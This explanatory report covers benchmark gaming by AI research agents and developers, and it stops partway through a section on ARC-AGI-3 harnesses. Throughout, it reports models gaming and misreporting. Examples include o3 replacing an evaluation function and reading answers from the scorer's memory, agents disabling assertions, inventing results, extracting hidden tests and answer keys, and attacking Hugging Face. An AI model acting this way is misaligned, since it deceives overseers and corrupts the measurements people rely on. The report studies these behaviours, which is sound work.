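# Benchmark gaming and self-judged progress in AI research agents: what exact verifiers prevent and what they do not

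## What is benchmark gaming, and what does a verifier check?

An AI research agent is a system, usually a large language model with tools, that chooses and carries out the steps of a research task, such as writing code, running experiments, or searching for a proof or a mathematical construction. Developers and outside evaluators report these agents' abilities as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmark gaming means raising a reported score without the achievement the score is meant to represent. Either an agent or its developer can do this, even unintentionally.

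A harness and a checker turn an agent's work into a score. The harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, calls the checker and records the result. The checker decides whether an answer passes, or how many points it earns, and it can be a program, a suite of tests, another language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares these options. Code is fast and gives repeatable verdicts, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model can grade free-form answers, but its verdicts vary from run to run. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

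The checker is often used in training too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, the checker gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Because the reward doesn't record how an attempt earned it, training on a wrong answer that passes strengthens whatever habit produced it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many now use the term for any cheating on a scored task, including evaluations in which the model receives no reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, treats cheating in such evaluations as a habit carried over from training.

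Models usually learn such habits through reinforcement learning, but other kinds of training can produce them too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which models learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

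The problem is older than language models. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. By then, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had listed about 60 such cases.

### From target to score

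Suppose a script takes a minute to read a file of measurements and print a table of averages, and its owner asks an agent to make it faster without changing its output. Real benchmarks contain more complex versions of this task. In one from METR's research-engineering benchmark RE-Bench, the agent must speed up a script that finetunes a model (trains it further) while keeping the resulting weights the same within a tolerance. A post on the blog of the course provider BlueDot describes this task.

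Four things form a chain here:

target → specification → checker → reported score

The target is what the owner wants, which here is the same tables in less time, for next month's files as well as today's. The specification is the written task, such as "for the ten files in this folder, print the same tables as the old script, in as little time as possible". The checker is a program that runs the new script, compares the tables and measures the running time. The reported score is the figure published in a paper or on a leaderboard, such as "six times faster". Gaming can enter between the target and the specification, between the specification and the checker, or between the checker and the reported score.

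A gap between the target and the specification lets the agent store the ten finished tables in the script and print the right one on request. The new script runs almost instantly, but it will be useless next month. Improving the checker would not help, because the script fully meets the specification as written.

A checker can test less than the specification requires. If it compares only the first hundred rows of each table, a script that computes a hundred rows and stops will pass. A wrong answer that passes is called a false accept. NIST, the US standards institute, found a case in its own evaluation logs. OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion (a built-in sanity check) fail when certain keys and values overlapped. The issue description suggested removing the duplicates, but the model disabled the assertion, and the unit tests passed.

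The last place gaming can occur is between the checker and the published figure, when that figure differs from what an untouched checker would give on an ordinary run. For example, the agent's script could replace the clock with a function that always returns zero. OpenAI's o3 did something close to this when METR asked it for a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. Its submission searched the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation step that makes the clock wait for the processor to finish. The first trick exploits a checker that leaves the answer within reach and the second corrupts the measurement, so one submission can game a benchmark in two places. A developer can also distort the published figure without writing any code, by timing the script fifty times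 and publishing the fastest run.

How a case is classified depends on the wording of the task. If the specification had included the words "for any valid file", the stored tables would violate it, and the fault would be in a checker that tested only ten files.

The chain is one way to organise these failures, and published taxonomies group them similarly. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use two categories. "Grader gaming" covers answers that exploit a gap in the automated scoring. "Solution contamination" covers agents that find an existing answer, for instance by downloading a later version of the software with the bug already fixed. Contamination usually belongs at the first join of the chain, because the fix is correct and the tests rightly pass it, but the evaluator wanted to measure the ability to find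 a fix. Krakovna and colleagues separate failures to capture the task, mistaken assumptions about the surroundings, and tampering with the reward itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the boundary between tampering and the other failures is blurry, since a sufficiently complete reward function could forbid tampering too.

### What an exact verifier settles

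An exact verifier is a program that checks answers against the written specification by exact computation, without judgement. If the program is correct and the agent cannot alter it or its verdict, it accepts only answers that meet the specification, which closes the chain's gap between specification and checker.

Exact verifiers often check a certificate, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever made the claim. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can give the factors 83 and 97 as a certificate. Multiplying them confirms the claim, even if they came from a lucky guess or an agent that was trying to cheat.

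A checker is exact only relative to a particular specification, and often for only part of it. If the specification for the averaging script covers ten named files, a full comparison of the tables is exact, but the script with the stored tables still passes. If it covers any valid file, no number of test runs is enough, because there is always another file. The certificate would have to be a machine-checkable proof that the two scripts agree on every input. Running time is a noisy physical measurement, so no certificate can make it exact.

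### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This general tendency is known in economics as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means what people optimise, which in the chain above is the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

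Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If a measured score equals true quality plus random error, the top scorers tend to have errors in their favor as well as high quality. Suppose an agent times 200 equally fast versions of the script, and the timing errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percent. On average, the version with the fastest measured time will appear about 5.5 percent faster than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

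Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed its designers planned for, so its readings stop tracking wind damage.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative ones need more words. If a trained scorer picks up on length, selecting answers by its score yields longer answers of the same quality.

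Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. The 2022 paper on overoptimisation excluded this variant on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate their scorer. In 2025, METR observed o3 replacing a benchmark's evaluation function with one that always reported success.

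El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimising the measure stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur, and that the law is more likely to hold when these discrepancies have a long-tailed distribution. This is worrying for benchmarks because a single exploit can raise a score from zero to perfect.

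### When is a score hackable?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two reward functions: a true one, $R_1$, which expresses what people want, and a proxy, $R_2$, which the system optimises. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the total rewards that it earns on average under each function. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

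$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A benchmark is hackable if, of two ways of behaving, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Let $\pi$ be the script with stored tables and $\pi'$ an honest rewrite that runs twice as fast as the original code. The script $\pi$ has the shorter running time, but the owner prefers $\pi'$, so the benchmark is hackable.

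An incomplete proxy can still be safe. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions rates all policies the same. Over a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because a system may never come across the offending behaviour, so the theorem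 is little guide to any particular benchmark. But since a proxy that is safe against every possible behaviour is hardly ever available, in practice safety has to come from limiting what the agent can do or how hard it optimises.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later gave a stricter definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary baseline policy, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under the baseline. The stored tables meet this definition, because the owner would have done better to keep the old script. A script that is 10 percent faster but is reported in a paper as 60 percent faster does not meet it, though the paper still misinforms its readers. Benchmark gaming includes both the stored tables and the overstated speedup.

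### Errors, shortcuts and intent

An ordinary mistake is not gaming if the checker catches it, because the agent loses points. But a mistake the checker misses inflates the score as much as a trick would. Selection makes mistakes and tricks even harder to tell apart. An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep one that is fast because a bug skips half the work, and training will reinforce such a bug even though nobody planned it. METR saw this ambiguity in a task that allowed only a few operations from a software library. Models often used forbidden operations and scored very well, and METR could not tell whether they were pursuing a learned strategy or had forgotten the instruction.

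Legitimate shortcuts can look like gaming from the outside. If the script sorts the same list a thousand times, changing it to sort the list once is what the owner hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37, the go move with which the program AlphaGo surprised human experts in 2016, at the desirable end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other end. They concede that no objective method separates the two. Sometimes the checker is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. For the script, the owner can at least test whether the speed-up holds on new files, using a clock that the agent cannot access.

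Identifying benchmark gaming doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating by its effect, as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST explains in the same publication that the evaluator's intent is what matters for validity. The model's own view is also hard to determine. After o3 produced its plan for the fast kernel, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably defended what it had done. Those answers bear on how far to trust the model with other work, but the kernel's score is invalid either way. Tampering can also leave a score unchanged. NIST found several models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The scoring system restores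 the original files before grading, so the edits didn't affect any scores, even if they were deliberate.

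## How do AI agents game the tests they are given?

Research agents have four main ways to raise their scores without doing the work. They find an existing answer, write code that satisfies only the tests they can see, interfere with the program that computes the score, or replace the task with an easier one that gets the same score. One run can combine several of these.

### Four routes to a score

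An agent with access to the internet or to a project's history can look up the answer. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. According to Rogero, the auditing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. This is a vendor's own study, and the figure depends on how the auditing model interpreted each run. A retrieved fix is poor evidence that the agent could repair a bug nobody has fixed before, and research consists largely of unsolved problems.

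Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, and found that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

If no answer is available, an agent can fit its code to the visible tests. During training, one OpenAI model found that the tests called its program with no input and checked only the returned value, so it chose to make the program report success whenever the input was empty. Shetty and Jain (2025) found similar behavior on GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software. Agents tuned their code to the distribution of the test inputs, stored the results of function calls for reuse, and deleted features so that the program had less to do. Storing results is a legitimate way to speed up software unless only the benchmark repeats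 the calls. On average, about 30 percent of a model's solutions were hacks. The correctness tests caught many of them, but hacks that passed made up 18 percent of all attempts.

The most blatant way to game a test is to interfere with the scorer, as o3 did when it replaced an evaluation function. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that was asked to make a program faster. The model considered changing the number of iterations in the timing test, which would improve the reported speedup without making the code faster, and noted, "This is simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm."

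In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed the agents' motive as wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

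An agent can also do less than the task requires without tampering with the scorer. Thaman gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a five-step machine-learning job: clean the data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. The visible checker confirmed only that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. After reading the checker's code, R1-Zero invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. A second check, which recomputed the results on hidden data, exposed the fabrication. In PostTrainBench, agents must train a small language model to do better on a given test. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents instead downloaded a version that others had already trained.

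A team at Berkeley showed that a program could score near 100 percent on several agent benchmarks without solving a single task. A near-perfect score on those benchmarks therefore does not by itself prove that an agent accomplished anything. The finding reveals a flaw in the checkers, but researchers have to watch real models at work to estimate how often they exploit it.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

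AI agents can cheat so often that a test gives no usable result. METR's best-known measure of progress is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

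METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

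None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting a cheating run as a failure gives too little credit to a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives too much to a model that could not. Transformer points out that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring rule could be part of the reason. METR considers none of the numbers robust, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of METR's conclusions.

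Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly to Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, found that it tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its runs on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. Rogero describes these as elaborate efforts to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

### How often do agents take an optional shortcut?

One model's behaviour on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how common gaming is. Researchers measure this by building tasks with a known shortcut and counting the runs that use it. Prasad and colleagues did this for machine-learning experiments. They gave an agent a training set and a public test set, and the agent repeatedly edited a program to improve its score on the public set. They then ran the final program on a hidden test set with the shortcut removed.

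In one of their three tasks, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 measured features, $\beta$ is a set of weights that an agent can learn, and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for entity $e$, unrelated to the features. A model that uses only the features can learn the first term but cannot predict the offset. However, the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can recover each offset by averaging that entity's training values. Its error on the public test then falls almost to the level of the noise. The hidden test contains only new entities, which have no training values to average.

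In the second task, some public test rows nearly duplicate training rows, so copying the answers scores higher than predicting them. In the third, every label is random, so no honest method can exceed 50 percent accuracy, and the right response is to report that the data contain no signal.

Across seven agents and about 1,260 runs, two model judges classified 57.1 percent of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent on the entity task, 72.5 percent on the near-duplicates and 16.3 percent on the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8 percent. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8 percent.

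These figures count gaming regardless of intent, because the judges' instructions covered both deliberate exploits and "ordinary optimization" that produced a program with the same weakness. A data scientist could defend the lookup on the entity task if the finished model would only make predictions for known users. The basic prompt didn't say whether this was the case and asked only for the lowest error. But in half of the runs, the prompt warned against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping entities, and the rate was still 54.0 percent, compared with 60.2 percent without the warning. Misunderstanding can therefore explain only part of the result. In the runs that both judges called hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88 percent of the time, though this often meant presenting it as a successful strategy.

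Thaman found much lower rates across 13 models, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. His benchmark covers data processing, searches through system logs, program optimisation and the reconstruction of damaged records, and it uses fixed rules to detect exploits in the log of each run. A run can count as an exploit even if its answer is correct. In one run, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. It came across an index that the grader used and copied the correct entries from it in two steps. The run received full marks for correctness and was also recorded as an exploit.

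The gap between the two studies is partly due to their different models, but the incentives also differ. On the entity and near-duplicate tasks of Prasad and colleagues, the shortcut gives a better public score than any honest solution can reach. In Thaman's tasks, an honest solution can earn full marks, so a shortcut only saves effort. An agent told to make a number as low as possible is in the first situation, and much machine-learning research gives agents this kind of goal.

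Task difficulty also affects how often agents game tests. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks, with more data and tighter limits, while leaving the available exploits unchanged. This raised the median honest solution from 12 steps to 23. The exploit rate of o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. The Claude increases are not individually significant, but no model's rate fell. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits jumped at the fifth step, the first that the grader checked against criteria hidden from the agent. He attributes the jump to agents taking more shortcuts once they can no longer verify their own work. If he is right, hidden tests catch false accepts but also encourage agents to attempt them.

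### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by cheating, which makes cheating simple to detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also uses short programming tasks, but focuses on how well model judges and held-out tests detect hacking.

If a test is obviously impossible, a model may take it for a mistake and openly repair it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to make success look possible in *CHEATBENCH*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety with ten categories. In most categories, the agent receives a demanding assignment and a clue that leads to a forbidden answer. Finding the clue is allowed, but following it counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

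In several categories, honest work cannot succeed, and the agent does not know this. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts a planted number. The writing task awards a tie only to text that nearly matches another candidate's submission. A drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. The scores therefore measure what agents do when honest effort keeps failing, not the share of ordinary work that involves cheating.

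Overall rates ran from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7, but they differed widely between categories. In mathematical research, the agent must try to prove an open conjecture in a workspace that contains or links to another claimed proof. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to access that proof in 62 percent of episodes, and GPT-6 Astra in 90 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest rate in this category, 52 percent, although its overall rate was 75 percent. Reading even the first few lines counted, whether or not the agent then rejected the proof. No checker assessed the agents' own mathematics, so these figures measure how often agents were willing to look at the proof, and it is unclear how much looking would inflate a score.

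Impossible tasks also arise by accident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity task that a faulty setup had made unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation infrastructure that it triggered a security alert.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers reward hacking, among other behaviors, across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking here means exploiting a loophole to score well without genuinely completing the task, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 had 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8 percent. All three rates are lower than those Phan and colleagues report for the same models, and the order of Grok and Gemini is reversed, but both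 sources put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two. GPT-6.2 Astra had the tracker's lowest rate, 0.8 percent, which is not directly comparable with the 47 percent for GPT-6 Astra in CheatBench because both the model and the test differ.

| Source | What agents face | What counts | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Modelling tasks with an optional shortcut in the data | A final solution that uses the shortcut or shares its weakness | 20.8–76.1% of an agent's runs |
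| Thaman | Multi-step tasks with an honest solution | An exploit in the log, even if the answer is right | 0–13.9% |
| Phan and colleagues | Hard or unpassable tasks with a forbidden answer nearby | Usually any attempt to get the answer | 11.2–77.9%, averaged over ten categories |
| iAfrica on Gray Swan | 25 scenarios with loopholes | A good score without genuine completion | 0.8–62.8% |

### What instructions and permissions change

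The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. METR tried this in 2025 on a machine-learning task, and Rogero reproduces the results:

| What METR added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve it only in ways its designer would have had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

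The table omits the number of runs, so the difference between 70 and 80 percent could be noise. Still, no wording came close to solving the problem.

In later studies, the effect of warning agents varied by model. Prasad and colleagues added a warning that cut the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked slightly more often with the warning than without it. Phan and colleagues found much larger effects. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered the overall score of GPT-6 Astra from 47.4 to 2.8 percent and that of Claude Fable 5.1 from 46.0 to 13.1 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only to 58.9 percent, and it rose to 79.6 percent when the added sentence instead asked the model to do its own work.

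One likely reason for the difference is that cheating in CheatBench is usually a discrete act, such as opening a colleague's file, that a model can easily recognise as forbidden, whereas using a leaked pattern in a dataset looks much more like ordinary modelling. If so, a plain instruction will work worst in data analysis, where telling a good feature from a leak takes judgement. This remains a guess, because the models also differ between the studies.

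The way a task is described can affect an agent's behavior as much as a prohibition. In one chess test, an agent was supposed to play on its own but had access to a chess engine. The original prompt said that the test measured its ability to beat the best current chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. When Phan and colleagues changed the prompt to refer to playing against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90 to 15 percent of games, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to zero, over twenty games in each condition. An impossible goal may lead a model to treat the engine as part of the exercise.

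The software around the model, called the harness, has less predictable effects. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases in its developer's harness and in 96.6 percent in a general-purpose one. Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a shared harness and found no significant change for either. A cheating rate measured in one setup can therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

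Small studies of remedies can mislead too. In early trials on PostTrainBench, Prasad and colleagues removed the rules against specific cheats, and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in two of three runs. When they asked it to log its experiments, it cheated in none of three. Every BaitBench run then included logging, but hacking rates were still high. Asking agents to judge whether each logged experiment was valid did not help. Agents hacked in 56.3 percent of runs with that request and 55.6 percent without it.

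Removing opportunities to cheat worked more reliably than asking agents not to cheat. Thaman restricted which files the agent could read, protected the files that affect scoring, and made the checks on its output stricter. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. This works for shortcuts outside the task, but in BaitBench the shortcut is in the data the agent has to study, so file permissions can't remove it.

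### Do more capable models cheat more?

Published results, several of which Rogero collects, disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, with GPT models as the exception. *ImpossibleBench* found the same overall pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. The SpecBench study of long coding tasks found less hacking among more capable models. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it, with no clear trend by capability.

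Part of the disagreement arises because greater ability can both reduce and increase cheating. A better model solves more tasks honestly, so it has less need of shortcuts, but it also explores its surroundings more thoroughly and finds more of them. Phan and colleagues could measure separately how often models found shortcuts and how often they used them. On the same examples, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did. They also acted less often on the clues they found, so having fewer opportunities only partly explains their lower rate of cheating. GPT-5 still cheated in 95 percent of the writing tasks and in every factorisation task, but in only 5 percent of the protein-design tasks.

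Whether cheating on a benchmark rises or falls as models improve then depends on the benchmark's difficulty. If the tasks stay fixed, honest solutions become easier and cheating may decline. If the tasks are always too hard, extra ability mostly helps agents find ways to cheat. Prasad and colleagues saw a related pattern within their own tasks. Hacking fell from 70.7 percent on datasets of 100 rows to 47.9 percent on datasets of 100,000 rows, where genuine patterns are easier to learn.

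How often a model games its tests probably depends more on its training than on its ability. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but their exploit rates were zero and 11.8 percent. He also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent. The rate was 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. The difference cannot come from the architecture or original training data, which the models share, but their later training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused it.

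The behaviour of one developer's models can also change quickly. Across the nine CheatBench categories that involve actions, the average cheating rate was 48.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 and about 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, both in Anthropic's own harness. The rate fell from 100 percent to zero in the writing task, but only from 87.5 to 62 percent in mathematical research.

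## How do developers inflate benchmark results?

A developer decides what data the model learns from, how many versions to test and which results to publish. These decisions can inflate a benchmark score even if the agent answers every question honestly and the checker makes no mistakes.

A developer can inflate a benchmark result by training the model on the test questions or close copies of them. It can test dozens of private versions and publish only the best result. It can choose a benchmark that suits its model, or compare the model with a weak baseline (the older or rival system that the new one has to beat). It can also give its model more attempts, more computation or a better harness than its rivals had, and leave out the runs that went badly.

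Developers often inflate results without meaning to mislead. Training data collected from the web often includes published test questions, and most developers have to choose among several candidate models at the end of a project. Picking the top scorer is sensible, but its score tends to be partly luck and so overstates its ability, as regressional Goodhart predicts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this bias remains even if no model has seen the test before and each takes it only once. An inflated score therefore doesn't prove deliberate gaming. Concealment is a stronger sign, such as when a developer tests 27 versions and lets readers assume it tested one.

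### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. An AI model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 percent of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models under anonymous names. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Academic laboratories had none. Arena did not require developers to publish these models' scores.

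Estimates of how much a developer gains this way differ. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the best rating among the versions tested. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in its list of findings but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the gain. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

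Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena correctly answered that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This doesn't rebut the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher rating and discard the lower one still benefits from that noise.

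A later estimate falls between the two sides' figures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena contests and found that the best of 27 versions would gain 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on the evaluation setup. The typical model had 3,464 votes of its own when it joined the live leaderboard, so luck should affect scores less there. The gain from luck alone was probably closer to Arena's figure than to 100 points.

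Not all gains come from luck. Arena argued that private testing helps developers find their best models, as a good benchmark should. But the model Arena's voters prefer may not be the best for other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its performance on other tasks barely improved. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

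Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, so its rating was poor evidence about the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI laboratories. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Arena's customers can test unreleased models on the same platform that supplies the public rankings.

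The two sides also disagreed over whether the policy was secret. Singh and colleagues called it undisclosed and said it favoured a few companies. Arena said it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. But it promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear about this.

Arena has changed some of its practices. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* required Arena to mark a rating from private testing as preliminary until the released model had collected enough new votes. Developers that want a rating published before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended.

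It did not adopt their two main proposals, to publish every private result and to cap the number of versions, for instance at three. Developers can still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw any of them. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the winner's rating, but they come from the same kind of voter, so they cannot be used to detect a model tuned to those voters' taste.

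### One model, two harnesses

The harness can affect a score more than the choice between versions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that humans can solve every game.

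In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported two top scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on games it keeps off the public web, but used a different harness for each.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer designed for its own model. With it, Astra's private reasoning carries over from one move to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, the software compresses it so the model can keep using its earlier work.

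OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time deleted a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. With retained reasoning and compression, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

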